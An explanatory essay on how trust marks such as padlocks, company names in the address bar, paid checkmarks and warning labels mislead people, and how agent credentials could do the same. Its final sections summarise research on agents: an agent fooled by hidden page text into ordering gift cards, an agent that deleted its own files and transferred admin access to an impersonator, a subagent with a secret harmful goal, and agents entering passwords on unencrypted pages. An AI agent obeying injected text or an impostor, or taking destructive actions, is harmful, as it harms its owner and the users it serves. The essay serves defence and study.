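Free certificates explain part of the rise. PhishLabs also told APWG that most phishing pages were on hacked websites, so many victims saw a genuine padlock that the site's legitimate owner had obtained. Honest sites were adopting encryption at the same time, and by 2023 more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used it. Once nearly every page had a padlock, it no longer helped people tell honest sites from phishing sites.

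In September 2023, Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral icon that opens a site's settings. The main reasons it gave were that encryption had become normal, people mistook the padlock for a sign of trustworthiness, and many didn't know they could click on it. Chrome still warns users when a connection isn't secure. In Google's trial, people with a neutral icon opened the settings more often and didn't report any confusion, but Google didn't report on the Chromium Blog whether they fell for fewer scams.

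The meaning of agent signatures could change in the same way. Large companies are among the first to sign, so early signed traffic may be unusually well behaved. A fraud team that studies this traffic could conclude that signed agents are safe. If attackers then get cheap credentials, abuse might rise from one in 10,000 signed sessions to one in 500. The team's conclusion would be wrong, even though a signature would still prove the same thing as before.

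### Company names in the address bar

Extended-validation certificates were meant to give website visitors more information than the padlock did. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that a legally registered business controls the domain. Browsers used to mark sites with these certificates by showing a green address bar or the company's name.

Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, asked 27 people to judge whether 12 web pages were real or fake. One group saw the green bar on real sites after reading about it in the browser's help file, another saw it without an explanation, and a third never saw it. The green bar did not help people spot the fakes. Fake pages that contained a drawing of a whole browser window, with its own address bar, fooled people 63% of the time.

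The people who had read the help file accepted more sites as genuine, including fake ones. The file also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers expected every phishing page to trigger one, so they trusted pages without a warning even when the green bar was missing. Warnings helped when they appeared. Pages with lookalike addresses fooled people 11% of the time with a warning and 48% without one. But the groups were small. Participants also knew they were looking for fakes, and people would probably be less alert in everyday browsing.

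In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that the mark could mislead even someone who read it carefully. He spent a total of $177 to register a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtain an extended-validation certificate for it. The well-known payment company of the same name is registered in Delaware, but browsers that showed a country next to the name would have shown "US" for both.

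The name on Carroll's certificate was correct, but another company had the same name. A registry of AI agents that shows websites only a company's name would have the same problem. Web Bot Auth avoids it by using domain names, which are unique. A person reading a log could still mistake a lookalike domain for the real one.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people respond to the mark in ordinary browsing. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a random 1% of its users, while another 1% was the control group. Each group included millions of browser installations.

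| Behaviour on sites with extended validation | Company name shown | Company name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Page loads that were on these sites | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Form submissions, relative to page loads | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with a closed tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Site-information panel opened | 0.25% | 0.02% |

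Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. People who could see the company name opened the panel more often, possibly because the name was a large target for accidental clicks, but they rarely did anything in it. Thompson and colleagues also looked at 20 popular sites individually and found a significant change for only one after correcting for the number of comparisons. People visited that site about 14 times on average when Chrome hid the name and about 19 times when Chrome showed it.

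In a separate survey, the team showed 1,242 people a PayPal or HSBC login page with the company's name in the address bar. Some versions showed the wrong country next to the name, such as Russia or Mexico. The wrong country didn't significantly affect how comfortable people felt about logging in, and no more than 8% of any group noticed something odd. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

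When people explained their answers, between 16% and 35% of each group cited the padlock or another sign of encryption as a reason to feel comfortable. At most 2% cited the extended-validation mark.

These results suggest that not every mark makes people careless. Hiding the company name didn't make Chrome users noticeably more cautious, so showing it probably hadn't made them less cautious. But the field experiment used real sites that many visitors already knew, so it might have missed an effect on unfamiliar or suspicious ones. Thompson and colleagues recommend prominent warnings, such as full-page ones, over small marks of approval.

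### Paid checkmarks

People can also be misled when the meaning of a familiar mark changes. For years, a blue checkmark on Twitter meant that the company had confirmed who owned a well-known account. On 9 November 2022, Twitter began selling the same checkmark for $8 a month without checking buyers' identities.

The next day, an account with a blue checkmark and the name of the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. The real company apologised for the misleading message. Other buyers impersonated Nintendo and the basketball player LeBron James. Twitter suspended sales on 11 November and resumed them in December.

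The price did little to stop the impostors, who needed only one successful post. An unverified fake account could have made the same announcement for free, but readers had learned to treat a blue checkmark as proof that an account was genuine. Readers who had missed the news about the change had no reason to stop trusting the checkmark.

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million for three violations of the EU's Digital Services Act, including the deceptive design of its blue checkmark. The Commission found that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. It noted that the law doesn't require platforms to verify users but forbids them to claim falsely that they have.

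The meaning of "verified" can change for agents too. Cloudflare plans to make its requirements stricter, which should make the status a better guide to an operator's conduct. But if a company loosened its requirements, websites that admit all verified agents would also admit those verified under the looser rules. Companies that verify agents could reduce this risk by publishing the date and version of the requirements each agent met, so that websites could decide which versions to accept.

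### When a warning or label is missing

Putting warnings on some false news headlines can make people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings, perhaps because readers think fact-checkers have checked those and found them true. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called this the "implied truth effect" in a 2020 paper.

In one study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of headlines. Warnings made people slightly less likely to believe the false headlines that carried them. But people who saw warnings on some headlines rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than people who saw no warnings at all did.

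In a second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines had warnings, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings. The warnings lowered sharing by 13.7 percentage points for the headlines that had them and raised it by 6.4 points for the other false headlines. If those effects stayed the same however many headlines had warnings, fact-checkers would have to flag about 32% of false headlines to avoid increasing the total sharing of false news.

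In practice, the effects probably depend on how common warnings are, because readers learn little from a missing warning when warnings are rare. Pennycook and colleagues also found that the implied truth effect disappeared when they marked some true headlines as verified, because readers could then tell that an unmarked headline might be unchecked.

Labels on AI-generated images can have a similar effect. In a 2025 study, Sandra Höltervennhoff, Jonas Ricker and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. When AI-generated images carried labels, participants found false claims with human-made images more credible. The missing label wasn't a good reason to believe these claims, because a real photograph can accompany a false claim. Participants found false claims less credible when they came with labeled AI-generated images, but the labels also made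 them doubt true claims.

Astral argues that labels on AI agents will likewise make unlabelled accounts look human, but offers no data. The experiments with headlines and images make the claim plausible, though neither tested how people judge accounts.

An invented example shows why this assumption could be reasonable and still mislead people. A social network has 1,000 accounts, of which 800 belong to people, 180 to honest agents and 20 to malicious agents. At first, no agent has a label. Then 162 of the honest agents add one.

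| | Before labels | Unlabelled accounts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 838 |
| Share that are people | 80% | 95% |
| Share that are malicious agents | 2% | 2.4% |

Once compliant agents are labelled, an unlabelled account is more likely to be human than an account was before, but it is also slightly more likely to be a malicious agent. Readers who guess "human" will be right more often, but they would be wrong to become less cautious with unlabelled accounts.

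Labels can still help the network's moderators. Of the 38 agents without labels, 20 are malicious, compared with 20 of all 200 agents before labeling. Moderators who can tell agents from people therefore have a much smaller group to investigate. The net effect of the labels depends on whether this benefit outweighs any harm from readers becoming less careful.

Pennycook's remedy would mean labeling some accounts as human as well as labeling agents, so that people would treat an account with neither label as unverified. A proof-of-human credential could support the human label, but its holder could let an agent use the account. People who didn't want a credential might also come under suspicion.

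### When software checks the credential

The evidence from extended validation certificates doesn't fully carry over to agents, because software rather than people usually checks an agent's credential. A person may never notice a company's name in the address bar, but a website's software applies its rule to every signed request. If the person who wrote the rule misunderstood what the signature proves, the software repeats the mistake every time.

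Cloudflare's baseline advice to most sites is to allow verified bots and agents. According to Biometric Update, to be verified, an agent must identify itself securely, behave as it claims to and not commit abuse. These requirements are stricter than requiring only a signature, but they concern the agent as a whole. A website deciding whether to accept a payment also has to consider the user and the session, and a valid signature does not show that either is trustworthy.

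A site can follow Cloudflare's advice and keep its other checks, since letting an agent read product pages is different from trusting it with a payment. The danger is that a rule allowing the agent onto the site could also exempt it from the fraud check.

Even skipping the fraud check can be sensible if abuse is rare enough. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 signed checkout attempts a day. Its fraud check stops 80% of frauds but also 1% of honest purchases. The shop loses $100 for each fraud it misses and $5 in profit for each honest purchase it stops. Without the check, it would make about $500 more profit a day from honest customers.

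If three of the attempts are fraudulent, dropping the check adds about $240 a day in fraud losses, and the shop still gains $260 overall. If 20 are fraudulent, it adds $1,600, and the shop loses $1,100 overall. The shop breaks even at about six fraudulent attempts a day.

A shop that dropped the check when there were three frauds a day might not notice the rise to 20 until customers disputed the charges weeks later. It could avoid this delay by running the check in the background without blocking anyone. If the check flagged more purchases than usual, staff could review a sample and let it block purchases again before the losses grew.

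A hijacked agent is harder to deal with because its credential remains valid. If hidden text on a web page makes an honest customer's agent order ten gift cards, the shop receives a correctly signed request. Similarly, the phishing pages on hacked websites had genuine padlocks. A spending limit or a request for the customer's confirmation could stop the purchase, but checking the signature again would give the same result.

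The signature may also cover less of the route than it seems to. *AI Identity* explains that mutual TLS, a protocol in which both ends of a connection prove their identity, authenticates only that connection. An agent's request may pass through several services, and the later ones can't identify who originally made it. A shop might correctly verify the last service in the chain and mistakenly treat it as the customer's agent.

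### When an AI agent decides whom to trust

Some developers leave identity checks to the language model inside an agent, which brings back some of the problems with human judgement. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which agents from different organisations exchange signed credentials before they work together. Ordinary software did the cryptography, but each language model had written instructions for which steps to take and when. The team chose this design partly so that the model could adapt the procedure, for example by having only one side prove its identity when that seemed appropriate.

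The tests showed that the exchange could work, but with limitations when the language model had sole control of the security procedures. A model can mishandle the steps around a signature check even though it can't forge a signature. Its flexibility is a risk because an attacker has a reason to persuade it that a step is unnecessary.

Some models have accepted very poor evidence of identity. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes tests in which a user claimed to be a model's developer. Qwen and Mistral could explain that a conversation can't prove who someone is, but they later accepted a quiz they had written themselves as proof, which Claude and ChatGPT did not do. Accepting the claim gave the user no extra access, so the tests show faulty judgement but not a break-in.

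Agents have made more serious mistakes when they had real permissions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) recounts cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave. In one, someone changed their display name on the chat service Discord to the name of an agent's owner. The agent accepted the impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and transferred administrative access. In another, two agents were rightly suspicious of an email but tried to confirm the owner's identity by asking a Discord account that might have been compromised.

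Cryptographic signatures would stop the impostor with the copied display name, but not every false claim. In A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate, each agent publishes a description of its skills, which other agents use to decide whom to give a task. *A2ABreak* (2026) points out that the protocol has no way to verify these skills. A signature on the description would show who published it, but not whether the agent has the skills it lists.

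The best evidence that a genuine identity can make an agent too trusting comes from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. In its tests, an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others) could consult four subagents, one of which secretly had a harmful goal. Each subagent had a label, and some labels showed whether the subagent belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. When the researchers reversed these family labels, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator got a response from the harmful subagent rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. The share in which that response determined the outcome rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

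The table gives the scores behind the study's finding that proof of identity increased final harm. Higher scores mean more harm. Every harness used the same model, Minimax-M3.

| Harness | Ordinary labels | Labels with proof | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

The paper's explanation is that proof made the labels more credible. OpenCode's result fits this, but OpenClaw's increase in harm is tiny. In Pi, hiding the labels also increased harm, so greater trust in them can't be the whole explanation. Proof also improved several other measures in Pi, and the orchestrator failed to recognise risks less often. The experiment shows that proof of identity can increase harm, but not that it usually does.

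When agents check websites instead of each other, they can make the same mistake as people who overlook a missing padlock. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether agents would enter passwords on unsafe login pages. Claude Opus 4.8 entered the password in 9.4% of cases with a misspelled domain or a security warning, but in 90.6% of cases where the domain was correct and the connection wasn't encrypted. Like the people in the 2007 study, the model was much better at responding to a warning than at noticing that a sign of safety was missing.

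Better instructions can reduce such mistakes. In one test, GPT-5-mini leaked passwords in 71.9% of cases, but only 22.4% when the researchers gave it the official domain and told it to compare that with the site's domain. But even an explicit rule to verify the domain didn't make agents check whether the connection was encrypted. Developers can build that check into the software that sends the password, so the model can't send one over an unencrypted connection, whatever a web page or user tells it.
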